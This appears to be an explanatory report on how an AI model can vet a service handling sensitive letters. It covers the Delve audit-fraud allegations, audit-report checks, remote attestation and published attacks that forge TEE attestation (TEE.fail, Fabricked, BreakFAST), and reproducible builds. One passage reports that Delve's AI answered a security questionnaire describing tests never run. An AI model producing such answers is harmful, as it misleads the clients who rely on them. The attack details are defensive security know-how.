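Delve sold software that helps companies prepare for SOC 2, ISO 27001 and other audits. Two MIT dropouts founded it in 2023, and it reached a $300 million valuation, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Its selling point was speed, which it attributed to AI. Delve is not an accounting firm, so it referred customers to outside auditors for the examination. Some of those customers handle Americans' health data.

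In late December 2025, an unknown sender emailed several hundred Delve customers, claiming that Delve had left a spreadsheet with links to the customers' audit reports open to the public and was writing the reports itself. A few days later, Delve's chief executive confirmed that human error had exposed a document containing customer information and links to draft audit reports. He denied that Delve was writing the reports and assured customers that their audits were valid.

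A former customer then investigated with people from other customer companies, and published the results in March under a pseudonym. DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, examined 494 leaked SOC 2 reports and 81 leaked ISO 27001 forms. The same sentence about scanning devices for malware appeared in 493 of the SOC 2 reports, as did a nonsensical one that counts "networking devices" and "virtual servers" as parts of a "cloud architecture including database". A third, with a grammatical mistake, appeared in 492.

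These figures count files that share a sentence. They don't measure how similar the reports were overall. Some of the drafts were tests or duplicates, so there were fewer companies than files. In one draft, the company's name was "g", and another had "sdf" where the customer's details should have been. Many companies start their system descriptions from a template, and DeepDelver acknowledges that some of Delve's rivals help customers write them, so shared sentences there don't prove fraud.

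The test results are harder to explain, because the auditor has to write them. In all 259 Type II reports in the leak, the auditor concluded that the control for security incidents could not be tested because no incidents had occurred. Every report also left out the same word ("because there no security incidents reported"). Three more controls had the same untested result in every report. One covered changes in key staff, and another covered insurance, though its stated conclusion had nothing to do with insurance.

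The last control was the deletion of a customer's data when the customer leaves. According to all 259 reports, no customer had left during the period, which DeepDelver gives as three months. If 259 separate companies each had a 5% chance of losing a customer in that time, the chance that none of them did would be less than two in a million. Some of the files are duplicates or tests, so the true probability is somewhat higher. Nobody had tested this control, which mattered most to anyone relying on such a report to support "never stored".

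The most serious allegation is that the auditors' conclusions were written before the audits. Some drafts already contained the tests, the results and the auditor's final opinion, although the customer had yet to supply a signature, a short description of the company and a diagram. One draft had one audit firm's name on the cover and another firm's licence number in the opinion.

A more innocent explanation is possible. An auditor might give Delve a template with "no exceptions noted" filled in everywhere, do the tests properly, and correct the text wherever a test failed. Delve told one customer that the drafts were only a starting point. DeepDelver compared drafts with finished reports for several companies and found no difference in the text beyond the auditor's digital signature. This is strong evidence against the innocent explanation but doesn't rule it out, because an auditor who tested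 everything and found no problems would also have left the text unchanged. The auditors' working papers would settle the question, because they should show who tested what, and when.

The investigation includes a customer's first-hand account, parts of which are embarrassing for the customer. Delve lowered its price from $15,000 to $6,000 during negotiations, and the lower price included ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if all the money had gone to the testers, they would have earned $30 an hour. The customer says that Delve later treated an automated scan as sufficient. The software offered ready-made minutes for board meetings that never took place. A public "trust page" listed security measures as completed before the customer had done any work, and more than half of them never existed.

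When a prospective client sent the company a security questionnaire, Delve's AI used the ready-made policies to answer about 70% of the questions, so the answers described tests that nobody had run. The company noticed but said nothing because it wanted the contract. An assistant that sends a vendor a list of questions may well get answers like these, and the person at the vendor who sends them may not know whether they are true.

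DeepDelver also alleges that more than 99% of Delve's recent customers went to one of two audit firms, and that Delve presented these firms as American although they operate from India using US mailbox addresses. An audit done in India can be good, but if the allegation is true, customers were misled about who did the work, and the firms signed whatever they received.

Delve denies wrongdoing. According to The Tech, its founders said in a video on 3 April that the posts were "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower", and that the posts mixed fabricated claims with selected screenshots and data taken out of context. Inc. reports that Delve attributed the similarities to standard industry templates. In saying so, Delve concedes that the similarities exist, and templates explain similar system descriptions better than similar test results. Delve also offered all its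 customers free new audits and penetration tests from April, according to Infinity Compliance.

Y Combinator, the startup investor that had backed Delve, removed it from its public directory. Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Embattled startup Delve has ‘parted ways’ with Y Combinator* reports that Delve's chief operating officer confirmed the two "have parted ways". *The Delve Scandal*, a blog post by Captain Compliance, another privacy-compliance company, reports that Y Combinator asked Delve to leave, hours after a second anonymous article accused Delve of taking another startup's software. An investor can drop a company because it believes the allegations or because it dislikes the publicity, so the split adds little to the evidence about the audits.

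In April two people brought a class action in Texas against Delve, along with the recruitment company Mercor and the maker of LiteLLM, a widely used piece of open-source software. According to ComplianceHub (2026), attackers had slipped malicious code into LiteLLM for about 40 minutes in March, and Mercor, which used LiteLLM, lost personal data. LiteLLM had obtained its SOC 2 report and ISO 27001 certificate through Delve, and displayed both. The plaintiffs allege that at least 494 reports were fabricated. That is exactly the number of SOC 2 files in the leak, so it probably isn't an independent count. As of spring 2026, no court had ruled on whether the allegations were true.

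LiteLLM has since left Delve for a competitor. The plaintiffs treat this as an implicit admission that the old certificates were inadequate, but a company might replace its certificates simply because customers no longer trust them. It is also unclear whether a proper audit would have stopped the attack.

Delve exposed draft audit reports, has separated from Y Combinator, and is a defendant in a lawsuit. Others can repeat the sentence counts because DeepDelver put the files online. The claims of invented evidence, pre-written conclusions and auditors who signed without looking are still allegations. However, the evidence for the pre-written conclusions is strong, and Delve has not publicly given a good explanation of the identical test results. An assistant doesn't need to wait for a verdict. If a service's only evidence is a report from the Delve leak, the assistant should treat the service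 as unaudited until it has a new report from an auditor with no connection to Delve.

### What the accounting profession did

Accountants had anticipated similar problems in a Journal of Accountancy article on "fast and easy" reports, published on 1 February, several weeks before the investigation. Terry O'Brien of the audit firm Schellman said of template reports, "You can compare any five of their reports, and they're all exactly the same". The article describes dozens of software vendors that promise results in weeks or even hours and send their customers to networks of small accounting firms, some with overseas operations. As a result, a few firms with few examiners might sign a very large number of reports.

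O'Brien and the other accountants in the article compete with those firms and charge more, so they have a commercial reason to complain. The vendors argue that their tools make SOC 2 cheaper and more accessible. That argument is reasonable, and the accountants accept part of it. Software that pulls records directly from a company's systems probably provides better evidence than a folder of screenshots.

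The AICPA enforces its standards mainly through peer review, in which one accounting firm examines a sample of another's work. In May it issued new guidance to reviewers. According to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026), examinations that yield identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and test procedures do not meet professional standards, and reviewers should class them as "nonconforming". Reading one SOC 2 file is often not enough, because it can't show whether other files contain the same text. If the timelines look unreasonable, reviewers should compare several examinations, often about five, led by different partners, with each other and with the previous year's reports. The AICPA planned to start contacting the leaders of scheduled reviews on 1 June, and it has experts re-examine some reviewers' conclusions.

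Peer review should catch the crudest copying, but firms normally have a review only once every three years, and each firm chooses and pays its own reviewer. A new firm's first review usually falls due about 18 months after it enrols in the programme, and by then it could have signed several hundred reports. An assistant that looks up such a firm will find no peer-review record, and can't tell from this whether the firm is careful or fraudulent. Peer review is also mainly meant to improve a firm's future work, so people who relied on its old reports may never learn of a bad result. ISO 27001 certificates come under a different system.

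### Why the worst sellers may want a seal most

An untrustworthy company can gain more from a fake or lenient certificate than a trusted one can. Suppose a certificate costs $5,000 a year. A well-known bank gains almost nothing from it, because its customers already trust it. A website that installs spyware might gain $50,000, because the certificate reassures visitors who would otherwise leave. If the issuer certifies anyone who pays, the spyware site buys the certificate and the bank doesn't. Economists call it adverse selection when the terms of an offer attract the people the other side least wants. A strict issuer prevents this by rejecting the spyware site.

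In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009), Benjamin Edelman, an economist then at Harvard, tested whether less trustworthy websites are more likely to have privacy seals. He took a list of more than 500,000 sites that customers of a large US internet provider had visited in early 2006, and checked which had a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known company selling them. He judged the sites' behavior using data from SiteAdvisor, whose automated programs downloaded files from websites to look for spyware. SiteAdvisor also gave each site a fresh email address to see how much junk mail followed.

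SiteAdvisor had marked 5.4% of the sites with a TRUSTe seal as untrustworthy, compared with about 2.5% of the sites without one. A visitor who knew nothing else about a site should therefore have trusted it less on seeing the seal.

Sites that collect personal data have more opportunity to misuse it and are also more likely to want a privacy seal, which could have produced the same pattern without adverse selection. Edelman therefore repeated the comparison among complex commercial sites only, and the difference remained. He also found that holders of BBBOnline, a rival seal with somewhat stricter requirements, were slightly more trustworthy than other sites. Only about 50 sites had both TRUSTe's seal and a bad rating, so the exact ratio is uncertain. SiteAdvisor's tests could detect spam and spyware, but not a company like OkCupid quietly giving away photographs.

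TRUSTe's checks were lax. In 2014 the FTC accused it of skipping promised annual re-checks in more than 1,000 cases between 2006 and 2013, and TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000.

Edelman's ratio doesn't apply directly to SOC 2, because large customers now demand a report from nearly every software supplier. Good companies get one too, so merely having a report probably isn't a bad sign. But companies still choose their auditors. A company with real controls can choose a demanding auditor, while one with none needs an auditor who works fast and asks few questions. The adverse selection is therefore in the choice of auditor, and a badge on a website doesn't include the auditor's name.

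### Checking a report

The assistant has to get the report itself, which may take some effort. Auditors restrict SOC 2 reports to readers who know enough about the system, and companies usually ask for a confidentiality agreement first. A person who wants 40 pages of letters translated might not qualify. Some companies publish a shorter version called a SOC 3 report, which includes the auditor's opinion but leaves out the table of tests. If the assistant can get only a badge, it should treat it as another claim by the operator.

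With the full report, it can make these checks:

1. The auditor's licence. US state boards of accountancy publish their licence records. The firm on the cover should have an active licence, and any licence number in the opinion should belong to the same firm.
2. The auditor's peer review. The AICPA keeps a public file of results. A recent pass is mildly good news, a deficiency in SOC 2 work is bad news, and a missing record calls for a look at how old the firm is and how many reports it signs.
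3. The scope. The system in the report should be the one that will receive the data. The subjects in the opinion should also match the tests. In one leaked Delve report, according to DeepDelver, the company claimed all five subjects, but the table contained tests for security only.
4. The subcontractors. The assistant lists every excluded supplier that would handle the letters, and asks for its report too.
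5. The dates. A Type II report should cover several months and end recently. If the company came into existence after the period began, something is wrong.
6. The exceptions and the untested controls. The assistant finds the few controls that matter for this user's data, such as deletion and staff access, and reads the result of each. "Could not be tested" means that the report offers no evidence that the control works.
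7. The boilerplate. The assistant searches for odd phrases from the test results in other reports it can lawfully see, as peer reviewers now do with about five at a time. Shared wording in the description of the company matters much less.

An assistant is unusually good at the seventh check because it can compare hundreds of pages in a few seconds and won't miss a copied mistake just because the page layout differs. But the check will become less useful, since a dishonest vendor can ask a language model to reword every report. Unique wording is therefore only weak evidence that an auditor did the work.

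Finally, the assistant can ask the auditor whether it issued the report. It should get the firm's contact details from the state board's records, because a forged report would list false ones. Auditors owe their clients confidentiality, so the service may have to give permission first, but an honest service has little reason to refuse. The assistant can also send the auditor the file's hash and ask whether it matches the original's. The hashes would differ even if only one exception had been deleted. However, a firm that signs reports without reading them will still confirm its signature, so its confirmation is only as reliable as the first two checks have shown the firm to be.

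## Remote attestation: how it works and how it has been forged

Remote attestation gives an assistant evidence about the server that is about to receive the data, whereas an audit covers what a company's servers did in the past. The evidence is a hardware-signed report that the assistant can check in about a second. The assistant would use it to test the translation service's claim that it runs "in secure enclaves".

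RFC 9334, published by the internet's main standards body, describes how remote attestation systems fit together and distinguishes three roles. The attester is the machine that has to prove something about itself, here the service's server. The verifier examines the evidence. The relying party acts on the verdict, and here it is the assistant, which either sends the letters or withholds them. In the simplest exchange, the assistant is also the verifier.

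### One exchange, step by step

Suppose the translation program is running in a TEE. When it started, the hardware hashed everything it loaded to produce the measurement. The assistant has not yet sent any of its 40 pages.

The assistant first generates a long random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the service. The signed report has to contain this number. Without the nonce, the operator could run the honest program once, save the report, replace the program, and keep showing customers the saved report. The number has to be long because an operator who knew that nonces had only 16 bits could collect a report for each of the 65,536 possible values, then reuse the matching one after replacing the program.

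Designers sometimes leave out a guarantee of freshness. Meta built Private Processing so that WhatsApp's AI features could work on messages inside TEEs. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), a twelve-week security review, lists 28 issues. One of the 8 high-severity issues was that the remote attestation didn't guarantee freshness.

Inside the TEE, the translation program creates a public key and a private key. It keeps the private key in protected memory and gives the public key and the nonce to the hardware, which puts them in a report with the program's measurement and signs the report. The operator could decrypt the letters if the report contained its own public key instead, but only the program inside the TEE can fill in that part of the report. The operator could run a modified program that fills in the operator's key, but that program would have a different measurement.

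The assistant then checks the report's signature. Each chip has its own signing key, and a certificate chain links that key to the manufacturer's root key. The check rules out a report that the operator wrote on an ordinary computer and signed with their own key.

A genuine chip can still produce false reports if its firmware, the low-level software that starts and manages the processor, is old. The assistant checks the firmware version, which the report includes, and whether the manufacturer has revoked the chip's certificate. Revocation means that the manufacturer no longer vouches for the chip's key, perhaps because someone extracted it. Manufacturers can be slow to do this. According to a history of TEEs on the security blog Unmitigated Risk, vulnerable machines kept their "trusted" status for months after the SGX.Fail research of 2022. The assistant should therefore set its own minimum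 firmware version.

The report also shows whether the TEE is in debug mode, which lets the machine's owner read the protected memory. Developers need this mode for testing, but a service that handles medical letters has no good reason to use it.

Then the assistant compares the measurement with an expected value, which ideally comes from a public build of the program's source code. This catches an operator who runs the published program with one extra line that copies every letter to disk.

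The assistant encrypts the letters only after checking the report, using the public key in the report. If it instead uploaded them over an ordinary TLS connection, the connection might end at the operator's front server, which could read the letters before passing them to the enclave.

Tying the key to the report should also stop an attacker from diverting the data to another machine, but in some current systems it doesn't. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) covers research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which combines remote attestation with the ordinary protocol for secure connections. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented an attack in which a client verifies an honest server and then encrypts its data to a malicious one. Meta's Private Processing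 is among the affected systems. SC Media attributes the flaw to the protocol checking what software a server runs but not where the server is. An attacker who has compromised one suitable machine may therefore be able to receive data meant for a different one.

### Passports and background checks

The assistant doesn't have to examine the evidence itself. Cohere sells language models to businesses and offers a version that runs in TEEs. Its *Remote Attestation* describes two arrangements from RFC 9334.

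Cohere uses the passport model on machines with Intel processors. The server sends its evidence to Intel Trust Authority, Intel's checking service. If the evidence passes, Intel issues a signed token that lasts a few minutes, and the server presents this to the customer. A program on the customer's side, which Cohere calls a proxy, checks Intel's signature on the token but doesn't check the evidence itself.

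On machines with AMD processors, Cohere uses the background-check model. The proxy sends a nonce, receives the raw evidence and examines it on the customer's own computer. For the graphics processor (GPU), which does most of a language model's calculations, the proxy still relies on Nvidia's service to compare the measurements with Nvidia's reference values.

The passport is less work for the assistant, but Intel decides whether the machine passes, using a policy that somebody registered with Intel. Intel could issue a valid token under a policy that accepts any program on any Intel chip, and that token would be worthless. The token contains the policy's name and hash, so the assistant should look up what the policy requires. A background check lets the assistant apply its own standards, including a minimum firmware version, but the assistant has to keep them up to date.

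In both arrangements, the check has to happen before any data is sent. Many AI agents reach their models through a router, which forwards requests to one of several model companies. The router decrypts each request and opens a new connection to the model company, so it can read everything, including passwords, and can alter the commands that the model sends back. Some routers run in TEEs to prevent this, but *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the clients of existing attested routers verify the TEE only after sending the request, so if the check fails, an unverified machine already has the data.

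The paper's own system, AEGIS, holds the text on the client's side until the check succeeds. The relay adds only about six milliseconds to each request, so speed is a poor reason to send the text before checking. Cohere attaches a report to every response, which arrives after the text has been sent. A customer could keep these reports as a record of which program handled which request, but they can't make exposed data secret again.

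Xie and colleagues also point out that the guarantee depends on the program that does the checking. Cohere, for example, wrote the proxy that checks its own servers. An assistant that installs a vendor's checker has to trust the vendor again, unless someone independent has inspected the checker.

### What a valid report leaves unproved

A measurement identifies a program, but the program may be badly written or malicious. NEAR AI, which runs language models inside TEEs, had this problem in November 2026. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that NEAR's servers used SGLang, an open-source program whose administrative functions should be protected by a password, but NEAR had never set one. Between 6 and 8 November, an attacker used a second flaw, in NEAR's own software, to reach those functions from outside and run malicious code within the TEE. The hardware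 worked correctly throughout. A measurement taken when a program starts doesn't change if somebody breaks into the program later, so a customer who checked the report that week could have found nothing wrong.

The measurement may also leave out something that affects how the program behaves. Suppose the translation program reads a settings file after the hardware computes the measurement, and one setting is the address where the program sends error logs. The operator can change that address without changing the measurement. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) warns that every unmeasured input and missing check can become a vulnerability. Its auditors found several vulnerabilities that compromised WhatsApp's privacy model, and Meta patched them all.

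A report for one server also doesn't prove that the user's data goes only to that server. Phala is another company that runs models in TEEs. Someone breached one of its servers, and in November OpenRouter, the router company that had supplied most of Phala's traffic, stopped sending it any. According to Miller, the breached server was running in a developer bypass mode, and the attacker had also broken into a monitoring dashboard outside the TEE. The TEE should have stopped the attack if used properly.

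Data is also exposed again once it leaves the TEE. As with audits, a subcontractor that receives passages from the translation program needs its own report. Replies need as much protection as requests. Venice, which resells access to models in TEEs, advertised end-to-end encryption, but the key for encrypting the model's answers travelled outside the encrypted part of the request. Venice's server rewrote that field every time, so an insider could have put in a different key and read the answers, as Miller explains. Even a well-designed system like AEGIS, which hides the text from the operator, reveals its length and when it arrived. The owner of the translation servers would still learn that somebody sent about 40 pages late on a Sunday evening.

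Finally, a valid report can be trusted only if the hardware works as the manufacturer intended. Researchers have repeatedly shown that it doesn't, by stealing the keys that chips use to sign reports and by making a chip sign a false report with its own genuine key.

### TEE.fail and the stolen keys

Researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a company called Synkhronix announced the TEE.fail attack in October 2025. It affects both of Intel's TEE technologies, SGX and TDX, and AMD's SEV-SNP. The attacker needs physical access to the server to insert a small device between a memory module and its slot, which can then observe data passing to and from the processor. The researchers built their equipment for under $1,000 from second-hand parts and described the work as within a hobbyist's reach.

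The processor encrypts what it writes to memory, so the device captures only encrypted data. But the encryption is deterministic, so writing the same data to the same address always produces the same encrypted value. An observer who works out that "K7" means "yes" at one address can recognise every later "yes" there. *TEE.fail* (2025) describes using this to build a dictionary that maps encrypted values to their contents, for data with few possible values. A processor could vary the encryption each time, but it would have to store extra information for every piece of memory, which would take up space and slow it down.

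The researchers used what they observed to recover the secret keys that Intel machines use to sign their reports. These machines had the status "UpToDate", the best that Intel's system gives, so an assistant checking the firmware version would have found no problem. Anyone who has such a key can run a program on an ordinary, unprotected computer and sign a report for it with any measurement they choose. The certificate chain would be valid, and so would the nonce, because the attacker can sign a fresh report on demand. A revocation check would detect the stolen key only after the manufacturer learned of the theft and revoked it.

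The attack also affects Nvidia's GPUs through the Intel or AMD processors they work alongside. The GPUs have their own confidential mode, but a customer relies on reports from both the GPU and the processor. With the stolen keys, the researchers ran work on a GPU outside any TEE and still passed Nvidia's attestation. SC Media reports that the attack also worked on AMD machines with Ciphertext Hiding, a feature AMD added to stop the machine's owner from seeing encrypted memory.

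Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, notes that the attacker must also compromise the kernel, the core of the server's operating system, and that the whole attack takes three minutes. The kernel requirement would hinder a burglar or a visiting technician, but it hardly matters when the attacker is the operator, who installed the operating system. The chipmakers' assurances for TEEs also cover a server whose kernel is completely compromised, according to Wombatech's *new physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025).

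### Fabricked and the misled processor

An operator can carry out the Fabricked attack without opening the server. It works against SEV-SNP, AMD's technology for protecting virtual machines, the simulated computers that a cloud company rents out, often many on one physical server. The hypervisor, the program that runs the virtual machines, could ordinarily read all their memory. To prevent this, AMD includes a separate security processor on the chip. This processor sets up a table that records who may write to each part of memory, and it signs the attestation reports.

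The parts of the chip exchange data over an internal network called Infinity Fabric. The motherboard maker's start-up firmware sets some of the routes. AMD's threat model treats that firmware as untrusted, so the security processor should be safe even if the firmware is malicious. *FABRICKED*, by Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, shows that it wasn't. The researchers changed the routes so that the security processor's writes to the table never reached memory. The processor registered no error and reported that the protection was on, while the table still held whatever the hypervisor had put there.

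With control of the table, the researchers could overwrite a virtual machine's measurement. Every time they loaded an altered program, the security processor signed a report with the original program's measurement.

They could also wait for the customer to finish checking and then switch on debug mode, which let the hypervisor decrypt the customer's memory. Each attempt had a 50% chance of success, and in 1,006 experiments the attack needed 1.97 attempts on average and took 1.59 milliseconds. The virtual machine can't detect failed or successful attempts. This second version is particularly bad for an assistant because the report was accurate when the assistant checked it.

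The attacker must control the hypervisor and the start-up firmware, as a malicious cloud company would. A translation company that rents a virtual machine controls neither, although it might if it owned its servers. Schlüter and colleagues tested one processor from AMD's newest generation, Zen 5, on a motherboard that accepts modified firmware. They didn't try the attack on a commercial cloud, because providers restrict firmware changes on rented machines and a mistake could have ruined one.

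On an AMD server without the fix for Fabricked, software on the host can forge different measurements and make them look valid, although Cohere assures customers that it can't.

The researchers reported the flaw to AMD in August 2025, and AMD acknowledged it. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) lists fixes for the main server processors, dated between 26 November and 15 December 2025. It describes the flaw as affecting some Zen 5 products, yet the fixes also cover three older series. AMD rates the severity 5.9 out of 10 and counts only a threat to integrity, meaning an attacker could alter data. The researchers showed that an attacker could also read data, which is what a user with medical letters would worry about.

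AMD published its notice in April 2026, more than four months after the first fixes. Schlüter and colleagues point out that cloud companies have to hear about a flaw before their customers do so that they can install the fix, even though a cloud company may be the attacker. Until customers are told, they can't know that a report from an unpatched machine is unreliable.

### Four related attacks

WireTap and Battering RAM, published shortly before TEE.fail, also use a device on the memory connection. Intel says both were specific to one generation of its server processors with DDR4, an older type of memory. WireTap only observes memory traffic, and some of the same researchers extended it into TEE.fail. Battering RAM also redirects memory accesses, and it affects AMD's SEV-SNP as well as Intel's SGX.

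*BreakFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) describes a software attack on the same internal network that Fabricked targets. The attack tricks the security processor into changing settings that the hypervisor has no permission to change. The researchers used it to forge attestation reports and switch on debug mode with a 100% success rate, on Zen 4 as well as Zen 5. AMD (2026) gives the more serious of the two underlying flaws a severity score of 8.5, and this time it counts the loss of secrecy.

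In StackWarp, a malicious hypervisor is again the attacker, but it does not alter the report. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* explains that the hypervisor can change how a processor core works and so corrupt the stack pointer, a value that a program uses to keep track of its place. The report correctly identifies the program that is running, but the hypervisor can make that program malfunction. AMD scores the flaw's severity at 3.2 or 4.6, depending on the version of the scoring system, and has released a fix.

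| Attack | What the attacker needs | What fails | Chipmakers' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | Physical access, under $1,000 of equipment, control of the kernel | Secrecy of memory and of the signing keys | Outside the threat model, no fix planned |
| WireTap | Physical access to a server with DDR4 memory | Secrecy of memory and of the signing key | Outside the threat model |
| Battering RAM | Physical access to a server with DDR4 memory | Secrecy and integrity of memory | Outside the threat model |
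| Fabricked | Control of the hypervisor and start-up firmware | Truth of the measurement, secrecy of memory | Fixed |
| BreakFAST | Control of the hypervisor | Truth of the measurement, secrecy of memory | Fixed |
| StackWarp | Control of the hypervisor | Correct running of the measured program | Fixed |

The chipmakers have fixed the flaws behind the software attacks but mostly not those behind the physical ones. Intel said after TEE.fail that it still considers such physical attacks out of scope, and SC Media reports that AMD plans no fix either. AMD does sometimes fix flaws outside its threat model. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes one that requires physical access, for which the company released fixes as an extra layer of defence.

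It's reasonable for a manufacturer to state which attacks its product doesn't stop, but a service misleads users when it repeats the product's promise and leaves out the exclusion. A company that writes "not even we can read your data" usually doesn't mention that it could do so by opening the server. Hardware with this exclusion also protects against less than the Confidential Computing Consortium describes, since the Consortium's threat model includes someone who pulls data out of the memory chips. An assistant that sees the phrase "confidential computing" therefore can't assume that the hardware meets the Consortium's description.

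### Should anyone rely on a TEE for private messages?

The EFF took up this question in September 2026. Messaging apps are adding AI features, some of which need more computing power than a phone has, and the companies say TEEs let them run those features safely on their own servers. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) don't accept that TEEs settle the question. They start from the expectation that only the people in an encrypted conversation can read it, and that the mathematics of encryption prevents the company from doing so. They are less concerned about AI features that run entirely on the user's device.

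The attacks above matter because, while end-to-end encryption leaves no readable messages on WhatsApp's servers, a TEE holds a key that decrypts them inside a chip that Meta owns and can physically access. dkg makes this objection to Private Processing in *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, a post introducing an article for the American Civil Liberties Union. The post calls the foundations of confidential cloud computing shaky, especially against an adversary as powerful as Meta, and recommends running any such AI on the user's own equipment.

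Defenders of TEEs reply that TEEs were never meant to withstand attackers with physical access. *TEEs Are The Worst They'll Ever Be*, a post from the company Flashbots, whose cryptocurrency software relies on TEEs, puts "attacks" in quotation marks when discussing WireTap and Battering RAM. It also points out that Signal, the messenger privacy experts tend to recommend, uses TEEs to find out which of a user's contacts have the app.

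The better argument for TEEs is that they make abuse harder and more expensive. On an ordinary server, one administrator can read a customer's letters with a single command, and a badly configured log can expose them accidentally. A TEE stops both. To get around it, the operator has to load malicious firmware or install a device in a server's memory slot, which a hacker who breaks in over the internet can't do. Either method probably involves several employees, any of whom might talk.

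This argument is sound, but the added difficulty is mostly in involving people and keeping the attack secret. If $1,000 of equipment lets an operator read everything a million users send, it costs a tenth of a cent per user. So a TEE protects well against carelessness, ordinary snooping and most outside hackers, but poorly against a company that owns the machines and has decided to cheat.

Much of the disagreement disappears once both sides specify what the TEE would replace. Private messages would otherwise be end-to-end encrypted with no AI on the server, so moving to a TEE makes the user less safe. The medical letters would otherwise go to a translation service on an ordinary server, where the operator can read everything, so a TEE is a clear improvement. *AI Assistants*, by de Alfaro, Fábrega and colleagues, reaches the same two conclusions. An assistant should therefore welcome a TEE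 at a service that has to read the data anyway, and be suspicious of one at a service that previously didn't read it.

### Custody and firmware

Even with a valid report, the assistant should ask who has physical custody of the server, because the checks in the exchange above don't establish where it is. If the translation company rents its servers from a large cloud provider, its own staff can't reach the memory slots. The provider's staff can, but they have little interest in the letters, so a physical attack would probably require people at both companies to cooperate. If the translation company owns its servers, any of its staff who want to read the letters could reach the memory slots without outside help.

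Custody is least certain in networks where anyone may contribute a machine. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an employee of Ritual, a company building such a network, discusses whether such a project could be trusted with a billion dollars and gives the answer "No, but I believe we can get there". The post treats a single TEE in a Google data centre as a separate case.

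The operator's statement about custody is also a security claim, so the assistant should look for better evidence. A statement signed by the cloud provider that this particular chip is in its data centre would be much stronger. It would also make it harder to divert user data to a compromised machine elsewhere, because the statement would not cover that machine.

The assistant should also check whether the machine's firmware is new enough to include the fixes. For Fabricked, AMD publishes the minimum firmware version number that should appear in the report: 5 for the EPYC 9005 series, 28 for the 8004 and 9004 series, and 29 for the 7003 series, where the assistant must also check a separate mitigation bit. (AMD writes these numbers in hexadecimal, so 28 appears as 0x1C.) An operator can't simply write in a higher number, because the key that signs the report depends on the firmware version.

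BreakFAST is harder to rule out because AMD removed the corresponding values from its notice on 24 September 2026, so the assistant no longer has a published number to look for. The main server fixes for BreakFAST came in the same firmware packages as those for Fabricked. A machine that passes the Fabricked check has therefore probably received both, but the attestation report doesn't prove it. The assistant can ask the operator which package is installed and treat the answer as an unverified claim.

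The assistant should keep these minimum values current and check the server against them before each transfer. If the server is behind, the assistant should wait for the update, because a later fix won't protect letters already sent. Current firmware doesn't protect against TEE.fail, though. If the translation company keeps its servers in its own office, the assistant should treat the claim "run in secure enclaves" as protection against outsiders and careless employees, and assume that the owner could read the letters.

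## Reproducible builds and public logs: tying the running program to its source

A valid attestation report gives the assistant a measurement of the program in the enclave, but it doesn't show which source code produced that program. A dishonest translation service could publish harmless code and run a different program, and the hardware would still sign an accurate report of the program that was running.

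The published code and the running program can also differ without the developer knowing. In 2020 attackers added malicious code to updates from SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software, by breaking into the server that compiled them. According to *Attestable Builds* (Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, 2025), the source code never changed, and investigators found the malicious code only by examining the build machines.

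Even when everyone is honest, most software fails the obvious test of compiling the published code, hashing the result and comparing the hash with the measurement.

### Why two builds of the same code differ

A build turns source code into a finished program, and many accidental details can end up in the result. Some programs include the date they were compiled, so a copy built on Tuesday differs from one built on Monday. *They don't care about this* (2026), a study of whether others can rebuild TEE software, lists more causes: a program may contain the name of the folder where it was compiled, archives record who owned each file, and some compilers generate random identifiers.

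*Nix* (2026) explains that the standard Unix function for listing a folder doesn't guarantee any particular order, so a build tool that processes files in the order listed may produce different output. The compiler version can also affect the output. *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem* (2026), which rebuilt old apps from an open-source app store, found that some versions of the Java compiler add methods that others don't.

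Most of these differences are harmless, but a hash can't show whether the cause was a new date or a backdoor.

To make a build reproducible, developers use a fixed date, sort the files, build in a folder with a fixed name, and specify the exact version of every tool and library. They must do this for everything the program depends on, since one component that varies breaks the guarantee for the whole, as *Kettle* (2026) notes. Some steps can't be made reproducible this way. Adding a digital signature, for example, usually requires a random number, and a predictable one could reveal the private key.

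Debian, a large volunteer-run version of Linux, took twelve years to produce its first fully reproducible system image. Hugenroth and colleagues report that the share of its packages that didn't reproduce fell from 6.1% in the 2017 release to 2.0% in 2023. Cloud services commonly run in containers, which bundle a program with the files it needs. Containers reproduce much less often. *It's Not Just Timestamps* (2026) found that few real-world container recipes gave identical results when built twice, and most still didn't after the researchers improved the build tools' settings. Among the container images they then inspected, 43% differed in their system logs and 20% in their compiled programs.

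If a translation service has no reproducible build, its published source is weak evidence of what its servers run, though the lack of one is hardly a sign of dishonesty.

### Who does the rebuilding

A reproducible build helps only if somebody outside the company repeats it. Users won't compile an operating system before sharing 40 pages of letters, but the assistant's developer could repeat the build once for each release and share the result with every copy of the assistant. The work is manageable, since Clang, a very large compiler, took 54 minutes to build on a rented server in one of Hugenroth and colleagues' tests.

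Some projects already have independent rebuilders. *No Snake Oil* (2026) mentions one for Arch Linux, and *Lila* (2026) presents a decentralised system for monitoring which packages reproduce. Rebuilding works best soon after a release, while the same tools and libraries are still available. In the F-Droid study, 94% of the old app versions that the researchers could rebuild still matched exactly, and some of the failures came from libraries whose versions had changed.

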